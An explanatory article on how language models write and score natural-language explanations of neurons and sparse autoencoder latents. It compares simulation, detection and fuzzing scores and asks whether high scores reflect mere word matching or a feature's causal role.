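# Do automated scores for feature explanations reward surface word matching?

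## Features, their explanations and why they are scored

Automated interpretability means using one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. Each description is usually a phrase or a sentence, and a single model can need millions of them. Nobody can check that many by hand, so researchers also have a language model test and score each one. They use the scores to decide which methods work and which descriptions to trust, but they disagree about how much a high score shows.

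### Tokens, neurons and latents

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list based on the tokens before it, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. By the middle of the stack, the numbers for the word "stop" can differ depending on whether "bus" or "don't" came before it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these numbers to neural activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

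A neuron is a single unit inside a layer. At every token it computes one number, its activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly and close to zero when it does not. Anyone with access to the model can run a large body of text through it, record a neuron's activations and read the passages where they peak. These passages sometimes have something obvious in common, but usually they don't. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron is active in quite different kinds of context.

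Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the lists of numbers from one layer. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions, which it draws from a large learned set called a dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as follows, where $x$ is the list of numbers at one token:

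$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and $z$ has many more entries than $x$. To get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the SAE multiplies every latent's activation by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training minimises

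$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a charge on the total activation. The charge, whose rate is $\lambda$, pushes nearly all latents to zero on any given token. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues explain, fewer than 60 latents are active at once. Latents seem to be easier to interpret than neurons, and their explanations get significantly higher scores. Neurons and latents both go by the name of features.

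Large SAEs have too many latents for people to explain by hand. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 267,000 hours, or more than 130 years of full-time work. A minute is also not long for reading a few dozen passages and finding a phrase that covers them. When the research group EleutherAI compared human explanations with machine-written ones in July 2024, the models explained 350 latents and the one human labeller explained 35.

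### From activating texts to a scored explanation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) proposed the procedure that most later work follows. They had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes three roles for language models in this procedure. The subject model is the one under study, the explainer writes the explanations, and the simulator tests them. Some later tests do not involve simulation, so the more general term for the model that does the testing is "scorer".

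Explaining a latent starts with collecting texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of general text through their subject models and recorded where each latent was active. In an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, about 30% of the latents were active no more than 200 times, and about 15% were never active, which left no texts to base an explanation on.

The explainer then receives a sample of the passages in which a feature was active. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70b, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked for a concise description. In one example, the passages included "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting explanation was that the feature responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return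 or reversal. Explanations based only on the passages with the strongest activations tend to be specific but fail on passages with weaker ones. If the sample covers the whole range of activations, the explanation may be so broad that it means little.

In the final step, the scorer receives the explanation and a fresh set of passages, without the activations, and uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. In simulation it predicts an activation for every token, in detection it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The more closely its answers match the recorded activations, the higher the score.

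A common example in this literature makes the test easier to picture. While working on the 2023 project, Leo Gao of OpenAI noticed a neuron active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". EleutherAI's version is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose one explainer describes it as "the word stop" and another as "stop in a negated command". A few made-up sentences show where the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

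| Text | The feature | Prediction from "the word stop" | Prediction from "stop in a negated command" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now. | active | active | active |
| The rain won't stop. | active | active | active, on a generous reading |
| The bus stop is closed. | inactive | active | inactive |
| She ordered a frozen pizza. | inactive | inactive | inactive |

"Stop in a negated command" is roughly right, though it misses "the rain won't stop", which is not a command. "The word stop" is a worse explanation. It has high recall, because it covers all the cases where the feature is active, but low precision, because it also covers many others, such as "bus stop", "full stop" and "emergency stop". EleutherAI also describes the opposite mistake, an explanation that mentions only "don't" and so misses "won't".

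Researchers need to test explanations because an explainer will generally produce a description even when the passages have nothing in common. In its summary of the 2023 work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. A low score is the right result for many features. Some have no simple description, and Paulo and colleagues want the procedure to give those features a low score rather than a plausible explanation that nobody questions.

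Testing explanations also costs more than writing them. According to Paulo and colleagues, writing a million explanations costs about $200. Testing costs about $5,900 per million features by detection, with 100 passages per feature, and about $36,000 by the cheaper form of simulation. This is a strong reason to keep the tests short and simple, and researchers have mostly done so.

### What researchers do with the scores

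Scores help people sort and improve explanations. Paulo and colleagues suggest using them to filter out bad explanations, tune the procedure's settings and train better explainers. OpenAI raised its scores by prompting GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples and then revise each explanation using the neuron's activations on them. It also found that more capable explainers scored higher on average. When people optimize explanations for a score, any flaw in the score can end up in the explanations.

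Researchers also use these scores to compare SAEs. Someone who has trained a new SAE wants to show that its latents are more interpretable than those of older ones, and reconstruction error does not measure this. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes an automated interpretability score alongside measures such as how well an SAE supports the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the SAEBench score as its only measure of interpretability. That score is the share of unseen passages on which the judging model correctly predicts whether a latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes scores of this sort as the main way to assess how interpretable SAE features are.

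Many scores are public on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features and stores their explanations together with the tests that language models have run on them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a typical stored fuzzing run for a feature of GPT-2 small. It has twenty activating passages of 17 tokens each and five non-activating ones, with the scorer's verdict on each.

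Other uses depend on single features. To steer a model, a researcher holds a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs, to try to change what it writes. To audit a model, a researcher might look for features connected with deception and check when they are active. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that steering, manual inspection and tracing circuits (groups of features that work together) often depend on selecting particular features, and that averages over a whole dictionary are then of little use. With millions of features to choose from, people will naturally start from the explanations and may trust one because it has a high score. The average score can be high even when many explanations are wrong, but someone who steers with a single feature needs its explanation to be right about what the feature does to the output.

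*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from its long-term project of decomposing models into interpretable components towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### What a high score might show

An explanation of the "stop" feature could score well simply because its words appear where the feature is active. A high score therefore may not show that the explanation captures what the feature means or what it does inside the model. The doubt about meaning is separate from the doubt about function, and a score can raise one without the other.

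One doubt is that these scores cannot directly show a feature's causal role, meaning what changes in the model's later computation or output when the feature's activation changes. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all compare an explanation with a record of when the feature was active, and none of them alters the feature during the test. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "active on periods" would describe it equally well in either case. Likewise, a perfect account of when the "stop" feature is active would not show whether it makes some next word more likely, passes on the fact that there was a negation, or has little or no effect.

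The other doubt is about lexical matching, where success depends on which words are present, whatever they mean in context. Gao and colleagues report that for the original "don't stop" neuron, an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" scored highly under the 2023 method. EleutherAI explains that this can happen because a simulator that marks every "stop" is right about all the strong activations, so its correlation is still high. It would be wrong only on sentences like the one about the bus stop, and a random sample of ordinary text contains few of those. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because latents in larger dictionaries are more specific, which leaves more room for an explanation to be too broad.

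Either doubt can apply without the other. An explanation might identify the contexts exactly, including bus stops, and still not help a researcher predict the effect of steering with the feature. Some features do respond to one word wherever it appears. For such a feature, "the word stop" would be the correct explanation, and a scorer that only matched words would be right to give it full marks.

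## How simulation, detection and fuzzing compute a score

The explanation "the word stop" can get a perfect score on one set of texts and about half that on another, even with the same scorer and formula. The explanation is equally wrong both times, but the error shows only when the texts mention bus stops.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the scorer. Given an explanation and a passage with one token per line, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also contains solved examples for other neurons and a reminder that most activations will be 0. The predicted activation for each token is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each number. If GPT-4 gives 70% to 0, 10% to 5 and 20% to 10, the predicted activation is 2.5.

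The software can use a separate prompt for each token. It can also put the whole passage into a single prompt, list every activation as unknown, and read the model's probabilities at those places. The single prompt takes much less compute, but it requires a model that returns probabilities for text inside the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues point out that the providers of the leading closed models do not offer this.

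The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. In a simplified form of Chen's notation, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

where $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $p_i$ is the prediction, and the bars stand for averages over every token in the set. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, around 0 when the scorer is guessing, and negative when it tends to get things backwards. Doubling all the predictions would not change it, so the scorer needs to get the pattern right but not the units. The sums run over all the passages together, which means a scorer can also gain by getting the general level of each passage right while being unsure about the exact token.

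Suppose a set has 20 tokens and the "stop" feature is active on two of them, equally strongly. Given "the word stop", the scorer predicts a high activation on every "stop" and zero everywhere else. When both lists contain only zeros and ones, the formula reduces to

$$r=\frac{Nk-nm}{\sqrt{n(N-n)\,m(N-m)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $n$ the number on which the feature is active, $m$ the number on which the scorer predicts that it is active, and $k$ the number on which both hold. If the text contains no other "stop", then $n=m=k=2$ and $r=1$. Adding one "bus stop" raises $m$ to 3 and lowers $r$ to $34/\sqrt{1836}\approx 0.79$. With four, $m$ is 6 and $r$ is 0.51. The table also includes an explanation that is too narrow rather than too broad, "stop after don't", which catches one of the two active tokens and misses the other because it follows "won't".

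| Other uses of "stop" among the 20 tokens | Score of "the word stop" | Score of "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall. That bias comes from the texts rather than the formula, which stays the same when $n$ and $m$ are swapped. In a long text where the feature is rare, $r$ is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$. Any usable set of texts contains passages where the feature is active, so an explanation that is too narrow will usually score lower. An explanation that is too broad scores lower only if the set also happens to contain passages that fit the explanation but where the feature is inactive.

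Simulation is scored on a small set of passages, half of them taken from the feature's strongest activations. Bills and colleagues used five passages where the neuron was most active and five random ones, a mixture later work calls "top-and-random". They also scored explanations on random passages alone. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for the mixture. Neurons are rarely active, so a few random passages reveal little about them. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple explanation that covers all its behaviour, although one might still cover its strongest activations.

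*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adapted the procedure to SAE latents. Its protocol takes a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and shows GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, then simulates the latent on five other high-activation fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. Random fragments would be preferable in a large enough sample, according to the paper, but a small random sample will probably miss the strong activations of all but the most common latents. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical latent is active in fewer than one context in 10,000. At that rate, five random fragments would include an active one less than once in 2,000 tries, and if the latent is inactive in every fragment scored, the correlation is undefined.

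The random fragments in this protocol must also have "non-zero variation", which excludes any fragment where the latent is inactive throughout. A fragment about a bus stop therefore could not count against "the word stop" unless "don't stop" also appeared in the same 64 tokens. Paulo and colleagues accept that oversampling the strongest activations biases the score, and describe it as a way to reduce noise while keeping the sample small. The bias also limits what a score shows. Bills and colleagues took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than accounting for most of its behaviour.

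Bills and colleagues considered ablation scoring the ideal test. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and looks at the model's output. This took too much computation for routine use, but they found correlation to be a reasonable proxy. They also had people compare explanations. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, and present this as a check against steganography, the possibility that an explanation helps GPT-4 predict activations through a code that means nothing to a human reader. The result is good evidence against hidden codes, but much weaker evidence that the score penalises overly broad explanations, because "the word stop" is readable and anyone who had seen only the top passages might well prefer it.

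The scorer is also a source of error. In Bills and colleagues' tests, larger simulators did better, but even the best fell short of human performance. A good explanation can therefore score lower because GPT-4 applied it badly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that any score that relies on a language model as judge is limited by how well the judge understands the concept. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70b for the same explanations.

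### Detection

Paulo and colleagues wanted a test that used more passages and gave the scorer a simpler task. They argue that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE latent is inactive on nearly every token, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all. A scorer that gets this right has therefore predicted most of what simulation tries to predict.

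In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five passages in random order, some of which activate the latent, and returns a list of ones and zeros. The passages include no marks or activation values. One solved example in the prompt uses the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The example answer is 1 for a passage about a Patriots tight end and 0 for a passage about months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiments, the scorer judged 100 activating passages and 100 others in batches of five. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

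The usual measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\,(t+1-f)$$

where $t$ is the share of activating passages to which the scorer answers yes, and $f$ is the share of comparison passages to which it also answers yes. Guessing gives 0.5. The averaging matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's first version had 50 activating passages and 20 others, and a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time, but with a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

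Van der Ben and colleagues report AUROC instead, the chance that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random comparison passage, with ties counting half. It makes use of a scorer's confidence where that is available. If all the answers are plain yes or no, the two measures agree:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=t(1-f)+\tfrac12\big[tf+(1-t)(1-f)\big]=\tfrac12\,(1+t-f)=\mathrm{BA}$$

A detection test of the "stop" feature might use ten activating and ten comparison passages. The explanation "the word stop" gives the correct answer on all ten activating passages. If "stop" appears in none of the comparison passages, $f=0$ and the detection score is 1.00. If it appears in five of them, $f=0.5$ and the score is 0.75. The explanation "stop after don't" would score 0.75 with either comparison set if half of the activating passages had "won't". With random text as the comparison, detection would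 therefore rank the broad explanation well above the narrow one, although each misses something that matters about the feature.

Paulo and colleagues' other results help show what counts as a high score. The median detection score was 0.51 for explanations assigned at random and 0.54 for an SAE with random weights. The explanations their pipeline normally produces had a median of 0.74, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

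### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation fits particular tokens. The scorer again reads an explanation and five passages, but some tokens in each passage are enclosed in markers. For each passage, it answers 1 if every marked token fits the explanation and 0 otherwise. The score is the balanced accuracy or AUROC of these answers.

Versions of fuzzing differ in where they put the wrong marks. EleutherAI's first version used only activating passages, seven from each tenth of the activation range. Five of the seven had marks on the tokens where the latent was active, and the other two had marks on randomly chosen tokens where it was inactive. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of marked tokens per passage. Other versions, including the stored runs on Neuronpedia, put the wrong marks in passages where the latent is inactive throughout. Chen has found that the number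 and position of the marks can then reveal whether they are correct.

In either version, the overly broad explanation "the word stop" is likely to lose almost nothing. In "Please don't stop now", a correct mark falls on "stop" and a wrong one might fall on "Please". A scorer given only the broad explanation would judge both correctly. In EleutherAI's version, the "stop" in "bus stop" could appear only in a passage that also contained "don't stop" or "won't stop". In the other version it could appear in any passage, but one random mark in a 17-token passage has a one in 17 chance of landing on it. With two or more marks, the others would nearly always fall on words like "the", so the scorer would correctly answer 0 however it judged "stop".

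Paulo and colleagues recognise this weakness. They write that an explanation that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection, especially when the tokens are common. Their example comes from an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9b. The explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further information about it, often in formal or descriptive writing, and the latent was active on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically correct syntax". The fuzzing score was 0.9, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the description. The detection score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, because linking verbs appear in nearly any passage and the explanation didn't specify which ones activate the latent. They recommend using both tests, partly because a gap like this one shows that the explanation covers the token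 but not its context. But the gap appears only for common words. "Stop" is rare enough that a random comparison passage will seldom contain it, so both scores would be high.

EleutherAI also found that its fuzzing scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were random. It suspected that the task was too hard for the model. If so, some low fuzzing scores reflect the scorer's limits rather than a fault in the explanation.

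### SAEBench's version of detection

*SAEBench* uses a much smaller set because it has to score many latents in each of a large number of SAEs. The same model writes the explanation and then uses it to judge 14 passages. Two contain the latent's highest activations, two are importance-weighted (drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen), and ten are random. Each passage is 21 tokens long, and no tokens are marked.

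The score is plain accuracy. A judge that answered no to everything would be right on the ten random passages and score 0.71, so these scores are not comparable with balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5. Each mistake lowers the score by 0.07. The explanation "the word stop" would get 1.00 if none of the random passages contained "stop" and 0.93 if one did. The ten random passages contain 210 tokens in total, so if "stop" made up one token in every 5,000, about 4% of such sets would include it.

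### Agreement with simulation and with people

Detection and fuzzing need some evidence that they measure the same thing as simulation, the older test. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, and treated it as a sanity check because it did not regard simulation as ground truth. Paulo and colleagues later compared the scores on 800 explanations using Spearman correlation, which compares only how two measures rank items. Fuzzing agreed fairly well with simulation, at 0.75, but detection reached only 0.44, which makes sense because detection does not test which token is responsible for the activation.

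Even fuzzing and simulation sometimes give very different scores. One latent's explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. To do well at fuzzing, the scorer only had to check whether the marks were on a link. Simulation required it to predict which parts of the link would activate the latent, which the explanation didn't indicate.

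Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, 700 in all, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. This is the best evidence that the three scores are generally useful, because it shows that they can separate explanations people find apt from ones they find irrelevant. It is weaker evidence on whether the scores reward word matching. A person who reads "Please don't stop now" could reasonably give full marks to the explanation "the word stop". Unless the rater also sees a sentence about a bus stop, the human rating will miss the same problem as the automated scores, and the two will agree.

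### Cost

Paulo and colleagues' full cost estimates, for a test with 100 passages per feature, also cover fuzzing, a second scorer and the more expensive form of simulation.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per million features, Llama 70b | Cost per million features, Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $5,900 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
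| Simulation, one prompt per passage | 104,900 | 5 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one prompt per token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Llama 70b and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores, so researchers can use Llama, the cheaper model, for those tests. Simulation scores were more sensitive to the choice of scorer. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it is fair to compare detection or fuzzing on Llama with simulation on Claude, which widens the cost gap to a factor of about 50 even for the cheaper form of simulation. With the savings, researchers can test more passages per feature and so sample weak activations better. But if the comparison texts are random, the savings alone do not add more mentions of bus stops to them.

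### What goes into all three scores

Simulation, detection and fuzzing each compute a score from an explanation, some texts and a record of the feature's activations, so the score doesn't depend on how the feature affects the model's output. An SAE latent's activation $z$ depends on the encoder weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the offsets, while the direction it contributes to the reconstruction is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. If someone replaced that column with a random direction, the latent would still be active on exactly the same tokens and its explanation would earn the same score on every test, even though steering with the latent would now push the model in a different direction. A neuron's outgoing weights don't affect its score either, because they affect later layers but not the neuron's own activation. Paulo and colleagues call these scores "correlational" for this reason, and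 propose a separate test, intervention scoring, which changes the feature while the model generates text.

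## What lexical matching and causal role mean

If a feature responds to one word wherever it appears, a score based entirely on word matching can still be right. Lexical matching is a fair criticism only when the feature depends on more than the word and the score is high anyway. This can happen because the explanation is wrong and the test texts don't reveal the error, or because the scorer matches familiar words instead of applying the explanation.

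### Explanations that give only the usual words

In a made-up example, two features have the same explanation, "the word bank". One is a token detector that is active on every occurrence of the word "bank". The other is a financial feature that is active wherever a text mentions a bank that handles money, whatever the writer calls it.

| Text | Token detector | Financial feature | Prediction from "the word bank" |
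|---|---|---|---|
| The bank raised its fees. | active | active | active |
| I have never been inside a bank. | active | active | active |
| The lender raised its fees. | inactive | active | inactive |
| We had lunch on the river bank. | active | inactive | active |
| The cat slept all afternoon. | inactive | inactive | inactive |

On a detection test made up of these five sentences, the explanation has a balanced accuracy of 1.00 for the token detector and 0.58 for the financial feature. It is wrong about the financial feature in two ways. It misses lenders, which a test with enough activating passages will reveal because some of them will mention lenders. It also wrongly covers river banks, which, like bus stops, lower the score only if they appear in the comparison texts. Without the sentences about the lender and the river bank, the score for the financial feature would be 1.00. The scorer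 applied the explanation correctly in every case, so a more capable scorer would give the same scores.

The negated sentence doesn't separate the two features, because someone who says they have never been inside a bank is still talking about banks. Negation is a useful test only when it changes whether the feature should be active.

Real features sometimes respond to a word in some contexts but not in others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, where GPT-4 had explained a neuron as responding to the word "most" and words related to comparison. The neuron was active on "most" in a sentence about "most people" but not in "She is the most talented artist in the group". These two sentences show that the neuron doesn't respond to every "most", but they are too few to establish what it tracks.

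In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. The word had the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs. They checked whether the latent most active on the word was also the same in both sentences. In GPT-2 small, SAEs on deeper layers were better at separating different meanings. An explanation that mentions only a word is therefore probably a safer guess in early layers than in late ones. The test covers only the most active latent, so it does not show that any one latent responds consistently to a single meaning.

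An explanation can also be too broad without relying on words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to pictures of pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" covers every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall is perfect, but only half of the animals are pets. "Animal" is a good concept that the scorer could understand completely, but it is too broad in the same way as "the word bank".

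### Scorers that look for related words

Suppose the explanation "a bank refuses someone a loan" correctly describes when a feature is active. One scorer reads each sentence and works out whether the explanation applies, while another answers yes whenever the sentence contains words from the explanation.

| Text | Feature | Scorer that applies the meaning | Scorer that looks for the words |
|---|---|---|---|
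| The bank refused her a loan. | active | active | active |
| The bank did not refuse her a loan. | inactive | inactive | active |
| The lender turned down his mortgage application. | active | active | inactive |
| The cat slept all afternoon. | inactive | inactive | inactive |

On all four sentences, the careful scorer gets 1.00 and the word-matching scorer gets 0.50, no better than guessing. If the test contains only the first and last sentences, both get 1.00. On that shorter test, the word-matching scorer would also give 1.00 to "a bank grants someone a loan", which is nearly the opposite of the truth. It gives good and bad explanations the same score on easy texts if they use the same words, and it scores a correct explanation too low on harder texts.

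The two faults need different fixes. If the explanation "the word bank" gets a high score for the financial feature, the test needs better comparison texts and the feature needs a better explanation. If the scorer ignores "not", the explanation may already be right and the scorer needs replacing. Harder texts would expose either fault, but a low score on them would not show which one caused it.

Vague explanations make it even harder to tell what a score measures. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the explanations in the 2023 GPT-4 dataset contained the phrase "related to". One explanation was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. A scorer has to choose an interpretation, and the easiest thing to check is whether a passage contains a word like "pizza".

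### Scores that involve no reading

A program can sometimes pass these tests without reading the texts or the explanation. Suppose that in a fuzzing test every activating passage has two marked tokens and every non-activating passage has four. A program that counts the marks will get every answer right. Chen calls a rule "explanation-free" if it uses only the test's construction: the positions of the tokens, which of them are marked, and which passage each belongs to.

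This is a serious fault, but it isn't lexical matching, because the rule would work just as well if the passages were in a language the scorer couldn't read. Swapping explanations between features helps distinguish the two. An explanation about football positions will score as well as one about banks if the scorer only counts marks, but it will do badly if the scorer matches words, since the passages about banks don't contain its words. Chen accepts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule and a shuffled explanation does not. A scorer that only matches words could meet both conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that the scorer understood the explanation.

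### Encoded and used information

All of this concerns when a feature is active. Its causal role is what changes later in the model when its activation changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measure it by removing one latent and comparing the model's output with and without it. In simplified notation, the effect of latent $j$ in context $c$ is

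$$\Delta_j(c)=\phi\big(D(z-z_je_j)\big)-\phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the list of latent activations in that context, and $z-z_je_j$ is the same list with latent $j$ set to zero. $D$ is the SAE's decoder, and $\phi$ is the rest of the model, which ends with a score for every possible next token. Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so the difference doesn't include the SAE's own errors.

A latent's effect can vary with the context. In one task, the model reads a string of random words, then a repeat of part of it, and has to predict the next word. A feature that helps with copying might raise the probability of "enlarged" in one prompt and of an unrelated word in another. In Gemma 2 2B, few latents had the same kind of effect in every context. The effects of features linked to copying and rule-following were mostly diffuse. Those of features linked to facts, such as which country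 a city is in, were more orderly but usually still involved several directions. So even a feature with an important causal role may not have a simple description like "makes the model talk about X".

The distinction between encoded and used information is older than SAEs. Information is encoded in a set of neurons if someone can work it out from their activations. It is used if changing those neurons changes the model's predictions in the corresponding way. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared the two in multilingual BERT, an older language model, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They ranked neurons by how relevant they seemed to grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number. To test for encoding, they trained small classifiers to read the attribute from the top-ranked neurons. To test for use, they altered the same neurons and checked which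 word the model predicted. When changing tense, they counted a shift from "makes" to "made" as a success, but not a shift from "makes" to "prepared", which also changes the verb.

Antverg and Belinkov found that the ranking that was best at finding a few informative neurons was not the best at finding neurons the model used. For Spanish grammatical number in the last layer they tested, altering 140 neurons from that ranking changed the word's number without replacing the word in 16% of predictions. Altering 80 neurons from a simpler ranking, which compares a neuron's average activation for singular and plural words, did so in 40%. They concluded that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same.

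The type of change to the neurons also mattered. Setting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender to zero in an early layer changed only 1% of predictions, none in the intended way. Moving the same neurons toward their average values for the other gender changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions changed as intended. A feature that seems to have no effect when set to zero may therefore still matter when its value changes in some other way.

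Huang and colleagues applied this distinction to explanations. Checking whether a neuron is active on the texts its explanation describes tests only whether the neuron encodes the concept. To test whether the model uses what the neuron encodes, they replaced the neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different input and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that input.

### Token detectors that matter and meanings that don't

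What activates a feature is weak evidence of how much the model relies on it, so a feature with an abstract meaning isn't necessarily more important to the model than one that detects a word.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 that is a fairly pure detector of the word "primary". Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strengths, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". This suggests that later layers use the latent to identify the word that has just appeared and predict the next one. "The word primary" would be a good explanation of when the latent is active, but someone who relied on it to predict the effect of steering would wrongly expect the model to write mostly "primary".

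They also found a latent in a late layer with the reverse pattern. Raising it made the model write about hair, with "her hair a mess" in one continuation, but hair-related words did not activate it. To compare features systematically, they multiplied each latent's direction by the model's output matrix and took the 20 tokens with the highest values. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much raising the latent promotes the listed tokens after a neutral prompt. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while the "hair" latent had 0 and 0.81. Few of the 6,800 latents they sampled from two sizes of Gemma 2 scored high on both. Many in the middle layers scored low on both, but they may still have an effect, because a latent can affect later computation without directly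 promoting its own list of tokens.

A feature that detects a word can also affect what a model writes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature that mainly detects "wait", which models often write while working through a problem. Steering with the feature could make the model write "wait" more often and so change the text that follows. That effect would be causal, but it wouldn't show that the feature represents reflection or backtracking.

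In the opposite case, a feature has an abstract meaning but no effect. Suppose a latent is active on exactly the sarcastic passages in a corpus, including ones that share no words, but later layers don't use its direction. "Sarcasm" would be a perfect explanation of when the latent is active, and it could pass every test with paraphrases and reversed meanings, yet removing the latent would change nothing. Real features are unlikely to be this clear-cut, but Hoang and colleagues note that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects. Making a test harder to pass by matching words therefore doesn't make it a test of causal role.

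### The critics' argument

Critics of the scores make several different points that are easy to run together. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Scores depend on the explanation, some texts and the feature's activations on those texts.
2. In ordinary text, particular words and the contexts they belong to tend to occur together.
3. The comparison texts rarely separate the two.
4. Causal role concerns what a feature changes later in the model.

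Scores use only activations, so by the definition of causal role they don't measure it, whatever the comparison texts are and however capable the scorer is. Explanations with high scores may still be right about a feature's effects, and the scores may even help predict those effects. For example, a feature active on French text might well make the model more likely to write French. Only interventions can establish how often such guesses are right.

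If words and contexts occur together, and the comparison texts don't separate them, a high score doesn't show whether an explanation captures a meaning or only lists the words that usually go with it. The explanation may still be right.

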